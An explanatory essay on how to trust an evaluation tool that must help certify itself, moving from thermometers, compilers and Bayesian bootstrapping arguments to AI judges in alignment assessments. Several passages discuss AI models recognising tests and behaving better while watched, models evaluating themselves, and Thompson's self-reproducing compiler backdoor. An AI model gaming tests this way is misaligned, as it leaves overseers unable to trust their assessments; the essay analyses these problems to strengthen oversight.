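# How to Build Trust in an Evaluation Tool Before It Is Approved

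## Tools that must vouch for themselves

An evaluation tool is an instrument, program, test or AI model whose output people use as evidence about something else, as a doctor uses a blood test to learn about a patient. Before relying on a tool, people need to find out whether it works, usually by comparing it with a better one. If no better one exists, they must either do without their best tool or use it to help determine whether it works. People working in metrology (the science of measurement), software engineering, laboratory medicine and regulation have found partial solutions to this problem, which developers of AI models now face too.

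Early thermometers are the standard example. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers graduated them by "Standards kept by each particular Workman", a remark quoted in NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name. Marking every instrument at the freezing and boiling points of water did not make their readings agree between those points. When a mercury thermometer marked this way reads 50 °C, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26, according to NYU's notes on a later chapter. As Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, choosing the fluid that expands in the right way seems to require the temperature scale that the fluid was going to provide.

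Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run, raise the same difficulty. Rust's developers write its compiler in Rust, so they need an existing Rust compiler to build a new one. The rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does* describes how a script downloads the current beta release and uses it to compile the next version. The first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, but the project abandoned it long ago.

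The newest case is an AI model that could help with its own safety tests. Testing produces large numbers of transcripts, and the new model may be the developer's most capable tool for reading them, although nobody has yet cleared it for use. An AI model that grades or classifies the behaviour of another model, or its own, is called an AI judge. In an alignment assessment, a developer or outside evaluator investigates whether a model behaves as intended, including when nobody is watching. The developer publishes such results in a system card when it releases the model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

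### The dilemma

When a tool would be the most useful instrument for assessing its own reliability, assessors who leave it out must use weaker instruments and may miss faults it would have found. But if they use it, its output counts as evidence only if the tool is reliable, which is what the assessment is meant to establish. Circular certification is the mistake of unknowingly approving a tool on evidence that is reliable only if the tool already is.

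*Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) takes a general version of this problem from the philosopher of science Julian Reiss. To know the value of a quantity, one must know that the measuring procedure gives correct results, but to check the procedure, one must already know the value. Since nobody has independent access to either, nobody can know either.

That argument rests mainly on its premise about independent access, which is seldom quite true in practice. A person can tell boiling water from ice by touch. A programmer can read a little machine code, and a researcher can read fifty transcripts out of fifty thousand. This access is slow or crude, which is why anyone wanted the tool. The practical problem is how much confidence a small amount of it can justify.

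Another solution is to declare that the temperature is whatever a chosen thermometer reads. Williams calls this the arbitrary solution and points out that it makes the procedure infallible by definition. That can be tolerable when people need a common unit, but it is no use for a safety test, because defining a model as safe does not make it safe.

Another response is patience. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) draws on Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to explain why the circle need not be vicious when viewed over time. Scientists start with a rough standard, use it to improve their theory, use the theory to build a steadier standard, and then repeat the process. But one can see that the process is succeeding only in retrospect, or by studying each step in its historical setting, which is little help to someone who has to decide about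 a release next week.

Anthropic's case shows how easily the argument for trusting a tool can become circular. The company judged that Opus 4.6's role in its own evaluation posed no significant risk, for two reasons. It thought that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026) objects to the second reason because that finding came from the assessment the model had helped to run. The first reason rests on experience with other models rather than on that assessment.

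### Self, relative and early use

People use the word "circular" for three situations that need different remedies.

In the simplest case, developers test a tool with the tool itself. The Rust build, for example, has an optional final stage in which developers use the finished compiler to build the libraries again. If the result isn't identical to the earlier build, something has broken.

In another case, the judge is separate from the tool but shares its makers, design, materials or training data. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) raises this concern about a later Anthropic model. The model's evaluators came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that this shows some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant, not that the model is unsafe. Shared origin is a matter of degree, so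 it is harder to spot and to rule out than self-judgment.

In the remaining situation, someone uses a tool before its approval is complete, perhaps to judge something else. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault did this in the 1840s. He used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus for testing air thermometers, even though his own results had discredited mercury as a standard. NYU's notes give several reasons why this was legitimate. One is that the mercury thermometers measured only a small amount of air in thin tubes, so an error in them could barely change the result.

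Regnault's mercury was unapproved, but it was not used to check itself. A shopkeeper who tests a scale by weighing the same bag on it twice is using the scale to check itself, even if it has a valid certificate. Waiting for approval would have answered any objection to Regnault's mercury, but it would not help the shopkeeper. An unrelated instrument would help, unless it was also unapproved. When a tool must be used before it is approved, the usual answer is staged admission, which means giving the tool more weight or access step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before.

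AI cases tend to mix all three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complained that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That could mean the new model graded its own transcripts or an older Claude model graded them, and the two situations need different checks.

### The vocabulary of checking

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The operator first compares the instrument's readings with the values of measurement standards, recording the uncertainty of both, and then uses that comparison to convert later readings into results. If a thermometer shows 50.4 in a bath where the standard shows 50.0, the operator subtracts 0.4 from later readings near that temperature. A reference standard is the object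 or instrument whose value the operator takes as correct. A traceability chain is an unbroken series of calibrations leading back to the reference standard, each with a stated uncertainty. Trust in a calibrated instrument therefore depends on trust in the standard, and an error in the standard carries over to every instrument calibrated through the chain.

Validation checks whether a tool is fit for a particular job. JCGM's entry *2.45 validation* defines it as verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use. Verification is confirmation that an item meets its requirements. A laboratory with a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water would still have to validate it for human serum. An approval's context of use is its stated purpose and conditions, and the approval does not hold outside them. JCGM separately warns that not every verification is a validation,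 since a tool can meet every requirement in a specification that is wrong for its intended use.

Accuracy is closeness to the true value. JCGM does not treat it as a number, but one measurement is more accurate than another if its error is smaller. Repeatability is the closeness of repeated results to one another when the procedure, operators, measuring system, conditions and place stay the same over a short time. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many is highly repeatable but inaccurate. Anyone can establish its repeatability with the scale alone, but checking its accuracy requires an outside reference. Much of the trouble with self-assessment comes from offering repeatability as proof of accuracy. Reproducibility is a stricter test than repeatability because the locations, operators and measuring systems change between measurements, so a local fault has some chance of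 showing up.

These definitions come from the vocabulary's third edition. ISO put a draft of the fourth, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), to a vote between April and July 2026. The draft defines accuracy and error more generally, in terms of reference values, and treats true values as a special case. This suits cases where the best available reference may itself be wrong. The draft also adds a chapter on properties that fall into unordered categories. The verdicts of many medical tests and AI judges are closer to these properties than to quantities such as temperature.

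For verdicts of that kind, the basic errors are the false positive, where the tool reports a problem that is not there, and the false negative, where it misses a real one. For example, an AI judge might review 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain misbehaviour, and flag 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 clean ones. Its false-negative rate would be 25 percent and its false-positive rate 5 percent, but only 15 of its 64 flags would be correct. For a safety assessment, the five it missed are usually the greater worry. Calculating these rates requires an answer key showing which 20 transcripts are bad, and this raises the original problem again of how to know that a verdict is right.

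The regress has to stop at a trust anchor, which is anything people accept for reasons that do not depend on the tool being assessed and can use as a basis for trusting that tool. An anchor might be a physical constant, a program short enough to read in full, or a set of transcripts labelled by hand, and it does not have to be perfect.

A check is independent if its errors have different causes from the tool's errors. Where the causes overlap, a shared fault can make the tool and the check agree when both are wrong. Williams describes how independence in the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes, protects against large-scale error, because if everyone copies one mistaken person, nobody votes correctly. If three judges are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases and all three are wrong together in 0.1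 percent. If they share one fault and always err on the same cases, both figures are 10 percent, and the second and third judges add no accuracy. The agreement rate alone does not reveal the shared fault, because judges who share it agree every time and so appear more reliable than independent judges.

### Accidental, planted and strategic faults

How good a check is also depends on the kind of fault it has to find.

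Accidental faults arise by chance or bad design. Nobody is hiding them, so simple checks often work, and they can be useful even when they rely on the tool itself. For example, GCC, a widely used family of compilers, can be built by having it compile itself repeatedly, after which the builder compares the results of the second and third stages. According to GCC's manual, a mismatch normally indicates that the second-stage compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug.

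It does very little against a fault that somebody planted on purpose. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an altered C compiler that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a secret password into it. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both alterations again whenever anyone rebuilt it. After one build, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source and they would remain in the compiled program. He remarked that an unintended fault of this kind would be called a bug, but a deliberate one should be called a Trojan horse. The intention matters to the tester because someone who plants a fault can choose where to hide it. Reading the source will not find this one because it is no longer there, and ordinary tests pass because it affects only two programs. A comparison of successive builds should pass as well, since each build carries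 the same alterations. A check that uses a compiler of unrelated origin is more likely to expose the fault.

Strategic faults are errors that a tool produces because it responds to being tested. Unlike thermometers, AI models can have them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness, its term for a system detecting that it is being evaluated. Anthropic's analysis, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, indicated that the model could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not say so. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of that awareness, it behaved somewhat worse. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting the results much.

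Even an independent judge may fail if a model recognises a test and behaves well for its duration. Two unrelated judges will read the same clean transcript and correctly report that it is clean. The transcript does not show how the model behaves outside the test, so adding more judges does not help. Testers have to change the test instead, by making it harder to tell from ordinary use or by interfering with the model's awareness that it is being tested. Those measures would not help with Thompson's compiler, which inserts its password whether or not anyone is testing it.

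## What a tool's good report on itself is worth

A tool that passes its own check may well be sound, but an assessor needs to know how much more likely the pass makes it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, answers this most simply in terms of odds. If a tool has a 0.80 probability of being sound, the odds are 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1. When it passes a check, the assessor revises them as follows:

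odds after the pass = odds before × (probability that a sound tool passes ÷ probability that a faulty tool passes)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A sound tool passes nearly any reasonable check, so a check's strength depends mostly on how often a faulty tool passes it. If a faulty tool passes as often as a sound one, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a tool has a 0.80 probability of being sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a sound tool passes its own check with probability 0.99 and a faulty tool passes with probability 0.95, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.04. The odds rise to about 4.17 and the probability to about 0.81. Now suppose the tool passes an independent check instead, which a sound tool still passes with probability 0.99 but a faulty tool passes with probability only 0.20. That pass multiplies the original odds by 4.95, raising them to 19.8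 and the probability to about 0.95.

| Check | Chance a faulty tool passes | Probability sound after a pass | Probability sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the tool failed its own check, that would be evidence against it, so the check is worth running if it takes few resources. But the assessor should expect a failure only 1.8 percent of the time, and will learn almost nothing from a pass.

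Repeating the weak check may add little, because faults tend to persist. A tool that passes once because of a fault will probably pass again for the same reason. If one pass guarantees all the others, the probability after 100 passes is still 0.81, whereas 100 independent passes would raise it above 0.99.

The formula also needs a starting figure, here 0.80, and philosophers disagree about whether any of that initial trust can come from the tool's own output. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to show that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. A liar will also say yes, much as an inconsistent formal system can prove its own consistency.

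### The driver and the fuel gauge

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to compile a track record of correct perceptual beliefs, but this relies on perception too. If a person believed, from looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look to confirm that it was there. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

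Anyone who makes this argument relies on perception to accept its premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity and argued that it need not ruin the argument. It differs from ordinary logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Suppose people are justified in believing what they see unless they have a reason for doubt, even if they have never shown that their eyes are reliable. Then they are justified in accepting each entry in the record, and the entries support the conclusion that perception is reliable. The argument still cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person will reject the entries too.

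Alston later conceded that the same defence would work for crystal-ball gazing. If gazing is reliable, its record can show that it is. The defence therefore cannot separate sources that deserve trust from those that do not, which is what someone approving a tool needs to do.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the difficulty harder to accept by describing a driver named Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. One day she sees that it reads full and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this on many days without ever looking in the tank, she has a perfect record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable.

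Vogel called this bootstrapping. He used it to criticize reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to accept her conclusion. The problem arises even without induction. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce from a single reading that it is reliable.

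Roxanne is comparing the gauge with itself, and a broken gauge would pass that comparison every time, just as a reliable one would. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1. If her probability that the gauge was reliable began at 0.80, it should stay at 0.80.

The philosopher Stewart Cohen showed how widespread the problem is. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses a case in which Cohen's son worries that a red-looking table may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step follows, but the boy has learned nothing about the lights, because a white table under red lights would look red too. The table's appearance therefore cannot count against that possibility.

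Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a person testing their own colour vision on a series of cards. The person judges each card's colour by looking, then notes that the card looks the colour it is. They know before starting that every card will seem to confirm their vision, so going through the cards cannot confirm it. Cohen allows that the test gives slight evidence that nothing is badly wrong, because the colours could have seemed to flicker or change and did not. But someone who always sees red things as green would notice no flicker either.

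Titelbaum turns this complaint into a definition. In a no-lose investigation of a claim, the investigator starts without justification for believing it. They know that by a certain later time they will have no justification for denying the claim, but will have justification for believing it if it is true. Titelbaum's example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way. If the jester is a ladies' man, some theories imply that the king is justified in believing it by the end of the evening.

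Titelbaum thinks that no correct theory of justification can allow this, apart from special cases such as memory loss. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The probabilities an investigator might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the one they started with, so a result can raise the probability only if another possible result would lower it. In the table above, the weighted average of the frequent 0.81 and the rare 0.44 is 0.80.

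### Trust first or grounds first

Some philosophers hold that a source can justify beliefs before anyone has shown it to be reliable. They include reliabilists and those who, like Alston, think experience justifies belief when there is no reason for doubt. Their best argument is that the alternative seems unworkable. If people had to establish a source's reliability before using it, they would need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, until they ran out of sources or returned to one they had already used.

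They still have to deal with Roxanne. James Van Cleve would accept her reasoning because he thinks any theory strict enough to forbid it leads to scepticism about everything. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) explains the view's appeal by asking why, if a method really is legitimate, someone shouldn't use it to certify itself. That has some force for eyesight, which nobody can check without relying on it. It has much less for a fuel gauge, because someone can check the tank with a dipstick instead.

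Peter Markie and James Pryor instead say that a circular argument fails because it cannot persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. Michael Bergmann adds that it cannot restore a person's own trust once they have reason to doubt the source. Both points are right, but neither explains what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. She doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable, but she has no doubts about it and nobody is arguing with her.

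Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule against feedback. If someone draws conclusions from some data and then uses them to support a further conclusion, the argument fails unless the data alone would support that further conclusion strongly enough. Roxanne's data are a list of gauge readings, perhaps full on Monday and a quarter on Tuesday. The list alone does not show that the gauge is reliable, so her argument fails, as it should.

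Cohen objects that the rule stops her too early. It lets her believe that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, but not that the reading matches the tank, although this follows immediately. Stopping her later is no easier. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, asks how she could be justified in believing that the gauge was right ten days running and still withhold belief in its reliability. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) objects that the ban is too broad, and argues that some relatively modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to rescue reliabilism.

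Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, gets Weisberg's result without a special rule. On Sunday, Roxanne assigns a probability to the gauge being reliable, given a certain series of readings over the coming week. If it gives those readings and she learns nothing else, she should assign that same probability on Saturday. She inferred her beliefs about the tank from the readings, so they are not further evidence that the gauge is reliable. Beddor is a reliabilist, which shows that reliabilism is compatible with rejecting bootstrapping.

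This also answers most of Cohen's objection. If the gauge reads full, the tank is full exactly when the reading is right, so the two claims have the same probability. If Roxanne gives the gauge an 80 percent chance of being right that day, and seeing it read full doesn't change that chance, she should be 80 percent confident that the tank is full. She was never entitled to the greater confidence that her perfect record required.

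That concedes a lot to philosophers who require grounds for trust first. In a 2002 paper, Cohen considered the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if they know it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle needs strengthening, so that the knowledge of reliability has to come first. Otherwise, Roxanne could learn about the tank and the gauge's reliability at the same time, at the end of her week, by exactly the same reasoning.

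Barnett defends a similar requirement for justification, under which Roxanne's reasoning already fails on Monday. She may believe that the gauge reads full, but she is not yet justified in believing that the tank is full. On this account, relying on a questionable source to judge itself is no different from relying on it for anything else, and nobody should do either.

Weisberg suspected that bootstrapping could still take a driver who already has good grounds to trust the gauge from moderate trust to great trust. His example was Starla, who knows that the *Times* is reliable, reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident in the next. Cohen replies that she was already confident that the first sentence would be true, whatever it turned out to be. By reading it, she learned only what it said. The driver likewise learns only what the gauge reads each day, which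 is no reason to trust it more.

Requiring grounds for trusting a source before relying on it gives a sensible answer about the gauge, but it brings back the regress. Crispin Wright tries to stop the regress by arguing that people are entitled to presuppose, without evidence, that a few fundamental sources such as perception are reliable. Critics reply that this shows only that relying on perception is practical. That may be the best justification available for trusting eyesight, since nobody can do without it, but people can do without a fuel gauge. As Titelbaum notes, Wright would require evidence that the gauge is reliable, so Roxanne may trust her eyes without such evidence but should check the gauge against a dipstick.

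### When a self-test is informative

Self-testing can still be useful. Roxanne's routine fails because she wouldn't count any possible result as a failure. In Titelbaum's version, her brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day so that the readings form no pattern, which removes even the clues she might have found by chance.

Without the brother, Roxanne can still partly test the gauge. Its reading should fall as she drives and rise when she adds fuel. A gauge that is stuck or whose needle jumps about would fail this test, but one that always reads a quarter of a tank too high would mostly pass. If the test catches half of all faulty gauges, a pass raises the probability that the gauge is sound from 0.80 to about 0.89. This is much better than nothing, but Roxanne should still carry a spare can of fuel.

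The tool must be able to fail, and somebody must be able to notice when it does. If Roxanne looks at her fuel gauge only after filling the tank, it can stick at full for months without her knowing. Titelbaum suggests that part of what makes a check independent may be that the person checking has access to any signs that something is wrong.

The fault must also leave intact the report that is meant to reveal it. A smoke alarm might have a lamp that lights when the battery is flat, but runs on that same battery. When the battery dies, the lamp stays dark and the owner assumes the battery is fine. A lamp that stays lit while the battery works would solve the problem, because a dead battery could not light it. Thompson's altered compiler, whose builds all match, is harder to deal with.

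Alvin Goldman's distinction between random and systematic unreliability explains much of this. If vision were randomly unreliable, people would see many inconsistent things and soon stop trusting it, but they might never notice systematic errors.

Barnett's example of a visitor to an island shows how much the kind of fault matters. The island's knights always answer correctly, its knaves always answer incorrectly, and its fools answer at random. Suppose the visitor, Raymond, starts out thinking the three types equally likely. He asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. Every knight and knave would say yes, as would half of the fools, so the probability that the islander is a knight rises only from 0.33 to 0.40, entirely because some fools are ruled out. Raymond would learn more by asking a question whose answer he already knows, such as whether two and two make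 four. A yes would then raise the probability to 0.67, because it would rule out every knave as well.

### Circles and mutual support

Sources can also support one another when nobody has certified any of them. Suppose a car has two fuel gauges with separate sensors, each with a 0.80 chance of being sound. A sound gauge gives the right reading, and a faulty one is equally likely to give any of ten possible readings. If the two agree, the probability that a given gauge is sound rises to 0.97, because a faulty gauge would match the other only one time in ten.

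If both gauges run off one sensor, and only the sensor can be faulty, they agree whatever is in the tank, so their agreement leaves the figure at 0.80. The driver therefore needs to know whether the gauges share a sensor before treating agreement as evidence.

Coherence is therefore not enough by itself. Roxanne's beliefs about her gauge and her tank fit together perfectly, but they would also have fit together if the gauge had been broken. Agreement between sources is evidence to the extent that they would have disagreed if one of them had been wrong. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* describes how theories and instruments are used to correct each other. This also requires that disagreement be possible, since a theory can correct an instrument only if its predictions can conflict with the readings.

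An assessor can often tell circular reasoning from mutual support by crossing out everything that came from the suspect tool and seeing what is left. Roxanne's notebook would be blank. A driver with two separately wired gauges would still have the other gauge's readings to compare with petrol receipts.

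## Getting accurate instruments from inaccurate ones

Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but the first makers of thermometers had no comparable check. People in this position have improved their instruments in two ways. Scientists studying heat used an imperfect thermometer to work out its own correction, then used the corrected readings to work out a better correction. Engineers compared imperfect objects in several positions to separate the instrument's error from the error in the object it was measuring.

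### From sensation to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that fluids expanded when things felt warmer, and they used this to build thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbered scale. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, points out that the thermoscope then contradicted those sensations. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but the thermoscope shows that they are colder. People trusted the instrument over their senses because its results varied less from one place or observer to another.

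A numbered scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling was hard to use as a fixed point because water containing little dissolved gas can rise above its usual boiling point without bubbling. The reading also depended on the vessel's shape and material, the thermometer's position and what the observer counted as boiling. Investigators kept the arrangements that gave the steadiest readings. They didn't need to know the true temperature to do this, since even a thermoscope, which has no numbered scale, shows whether a reading has changed.

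With freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100, a maker could divide the space between them into equal parts. Between those points the fluids still disagreed, as these fuller figures from NYU's notes on Chang show:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could tell which fluid expanded evenly without a thermometer that was already correct, a difficulty that Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement.

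In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get true temperatures by mixing water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two, and other proportions should give other points on the scale. In a mixture that should have been at 40 on his 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids he listed.

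De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures of hot and cold water were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. De Luc had replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water, which nobody could test without a thermometer either.

### Regnault's test of agreement

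Regnault avoided theories of heat as far as he could. In the 1840s he tested thermometers for what he called comparability, meaning that all thermometers of one type must give the same reading in the same conditions. The test assumes little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one must be wrong, whichever theory of heat is correct.

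Regnault's mercury thermometers all agreed at 100 °C but disagreed at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. They disagreed because the glass expands along with the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and compared them up to about 340 °C, where they differed by only 0.3 degrees.

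This test is better at rejecting thermometers than at approving them. A type of thermometer could pass even if its fluid expanded unevenly, as long as every specimen was uneven in the same way. NYU's notes also raise the question of what Regnault would have done if several types had passed but disagreed with one another, or if none had passed. This was a real risk, because gases do not all behave alike. A thermometer he filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees below an air thermometer at about 320 °C.

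### Kelvin's scale and repeated correction

Even with a good air thermometer, the temperature scale still depended on the properties of air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. His second version, from 1854, uses a Carnot engine, an imaginary engine that turns heat into work without friction or other losses. If it takes in heat Q1 at temperature T1 and gives out heat Q2 at a lower temperature T2, then:

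T1 ÷ T2 = Q1 ÷ Q2

An engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300 is working between temperatures in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever is inside it.

Nobody can build such an engine, so Thomson still had to connect his definition to real thermometers. He argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow the absolute scale exactly. He and James Joule then forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would have stayed at the same temperature, so the slight cooling of real gases helped them calculate how far those gases departed from the ideal. Their results, reproduced in NYU's notes on the later chapter, showed that an air thermometer set to be correct at 0 and 100 °C would read 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C.

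There was still a circle, because the correction depended on the absolute temperature that it was supposed to provide. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by starting from an approximation. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as:

pv = (1 − φ)RT

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ the gas's small departure from the ideal. Joule and Thomson's results gave an estimate of that departure:

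φ = 0.001173 × (p ÷ p0) × (T0 ÷ T)³

In this formula, p0 is standard pressure and T0 is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Since T was unknown, Callendar and Le Chatelier used the air thermometer's reading instead. This gave them a value for φ, which they could use to correct that reading. Someone could then put the corrected reading into the formula and repeat the process.

The process works because the correction is small and barely changes when the temperature used to calculate it is slightly wrong. At standard pressure and 300 °C, φ is about 0.00013. An error of 0.41 degrees in the temperature used changes φ by about 0.2 percent, which alters the corrected temperature by less than 0.0002 degrees. A second round reduces the remaining error further.

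If φ had been large and had changed steeply with temperature, each round could have made the reading worse. Anyone who wants to rely on the method should therefore show that the corrections shrink. NYU's notes add that this has to hold for every gas thermometer, since the absolute scale is supposed to be independent of the gas. If the formula for φ were wrong, repeating the correction would not fix the mistake, and the readings would settle on the wrong temperature.

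Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People build each stage of knowledge on the previous one to better achieve an aim, such as consistency or precision. They don't have to fully justify each step, as long as each stage improves on the last. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) extends the idea to smell tests, including those that researchers use to study links between a declining sense of smell and neurodegenerative disorders.

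A person using this method can end up rejecting the starting point, which someone who certifies a thermometer by its own readings cannot do. Sensations of hot and cold led people to build thermoscopes, which they then used to correct those sensations. Scientists later used the air thermometer to put the absolute scale into practice, then used that scale to correct the air thermometer.

### Could all the instruments be wrong together?

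Instruments could agree with one another and with current theory but still share a systematic error. Chang and van Fraassen both accept that nobody has independent access to temperature itself, and Chang concludes that scientific progress can't mean getting closer to the truth in that sense. Someone deciding whether to rely on an instrument may find this unsatisfying.

How worrying the objection is depends on how hard it was for the instruments to agree. A comment on the forum post *Epistemic security* gives an example. Suppose everyone believes that a machine squares numbers, but it actually raises them to the power 2.001. If they enter 5 twice, they get the same answer both times. The answer for 6 also equals the answer for 2 multiplied by the answer for 3, as it would if the machine squared numbers. But the answer for 4 should be four times the answer for 2, and the machine gives 16.022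 instead of 16.011. Repeating the first two checks would never have revealed this fault.

Isaac argues that good measurement has two features that consistency alone doesn't explain. The first is convergence, where methods that rely on different theories give the same value. Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance), by watching tiny grains jiggle in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron using drops of oil, and calculated the constant from that. Perrin used the jiggling as evidence, while in Millikan's experiment it disturbed the drops. A mistake in the theory of the jiggling would be unlikely to shift both results by the same amount.

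The other feature is precision. Scientists can't redefine the distance between 3.1 and 3.2 to suit a new discovery, as they can with the boundary between planets and other objects. Repeated readings can come closer together only if the thing they measure is stable. In the late nineteenth century, scientists typically knew Avogadro's constant to two or three significant figures. By 1911 Millikan had four, and by 2014 scientists had at least nine. Isaac concludes that successful measurements find real fixed points in the world, and that the distances between these points will survive even if theories about them change.

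This reply depends mainly on convergence, because a wrong instrument can be very precise. Measured with a water thermometer, a certain wax could always melt at exactly 26 °C, while a mercury thermometer gives 50 °C. Both melting points would be stable, but the thermometers would disagree about how far they are from freezing. Isaac requires convergence as well as precision, so this isn't a counterexample to his view. But relying on convergence makes his reply weaker when every available method shares an assumption. As he acknowledges, all the methods for finding Avogadro's constant assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the value without independently supporting that assumption.

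*Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) discusses a harder case, in which a new instrument measures beyond the range of the old one. The two may agree wherever both work, but the new one could still have an error that appears only beyond the old one's range. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who produced higher pressures than anyone before him, met this problem with spring gauges. At high pressures, their readings depended on whether the pressure was rising or falling. At low pressures, this effect could be too small to notice, so a gauge could pass calibration there and still be unsuitable for his experiments.

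The philosopher Eran Tal argues that calibration has to begin by assuming that both instruments measure the same quantity. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a difference between them was an error. Jalloh replies that this assumption can sometimes get support from a model that does not depend on how either instrument works. His example is dimensional analysis, which checks how a quantity is built up from mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Pressure is force divided by area, which gives M/(LT²). A mercury column measures pressure as height times density times gravitational acceleration:

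L × M/L³ × L/T² = M/(LT²)

The dimensions match. If they hadn't, the column's height, density and gravity could not together have given a pressure.

Bridgman used this kind of reasoning when he developed a gauge based on the electrical resistance of metals, which usually falls under pressure. Pressure also changes a metal's volume, which affects its resistance, so he needed to understand how compressible metals are. Max Born had explained the compressibility of salt crystals by electric forces between charged atoms. When Bridgman asked whether this could work for metals too, he found that the charge of an electron, e, and the distance between atoms, δ, can be combined as δ⁴/e², which has the dimensions of compressibility in the units he used. He would generally have expected to need three quantities to get the dimensions of a fourth, so he took the match as evidence that Born's approach applied.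 The argument doesn't depend on how the gauge works, so a fault in the gauge could not have produced the match.

Jalloh treats matching dimensions as necessary but not sufficient. They can't show whether a gauge reads 10 percent too high, and they can't always distinguish two quantities, since torque and energy have the same dimensions. Matching dimensions therefore only partly answer the objection, and they can't help in sciences whose quantities don't have dimensions of this kind. Jalloh says those sciences would need some other outside support.

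### Making three flat plates

Engineers check whether things are flat against a surface plate, a very flat piece of metal or stone. The first one has to be made without a flat surface to copy. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, makers originally filed and lapped two pieces of iron until they fitted together. But a good fit didn't prove that the plates were flat, because a domed plate can fit perfectly into a hollow one.

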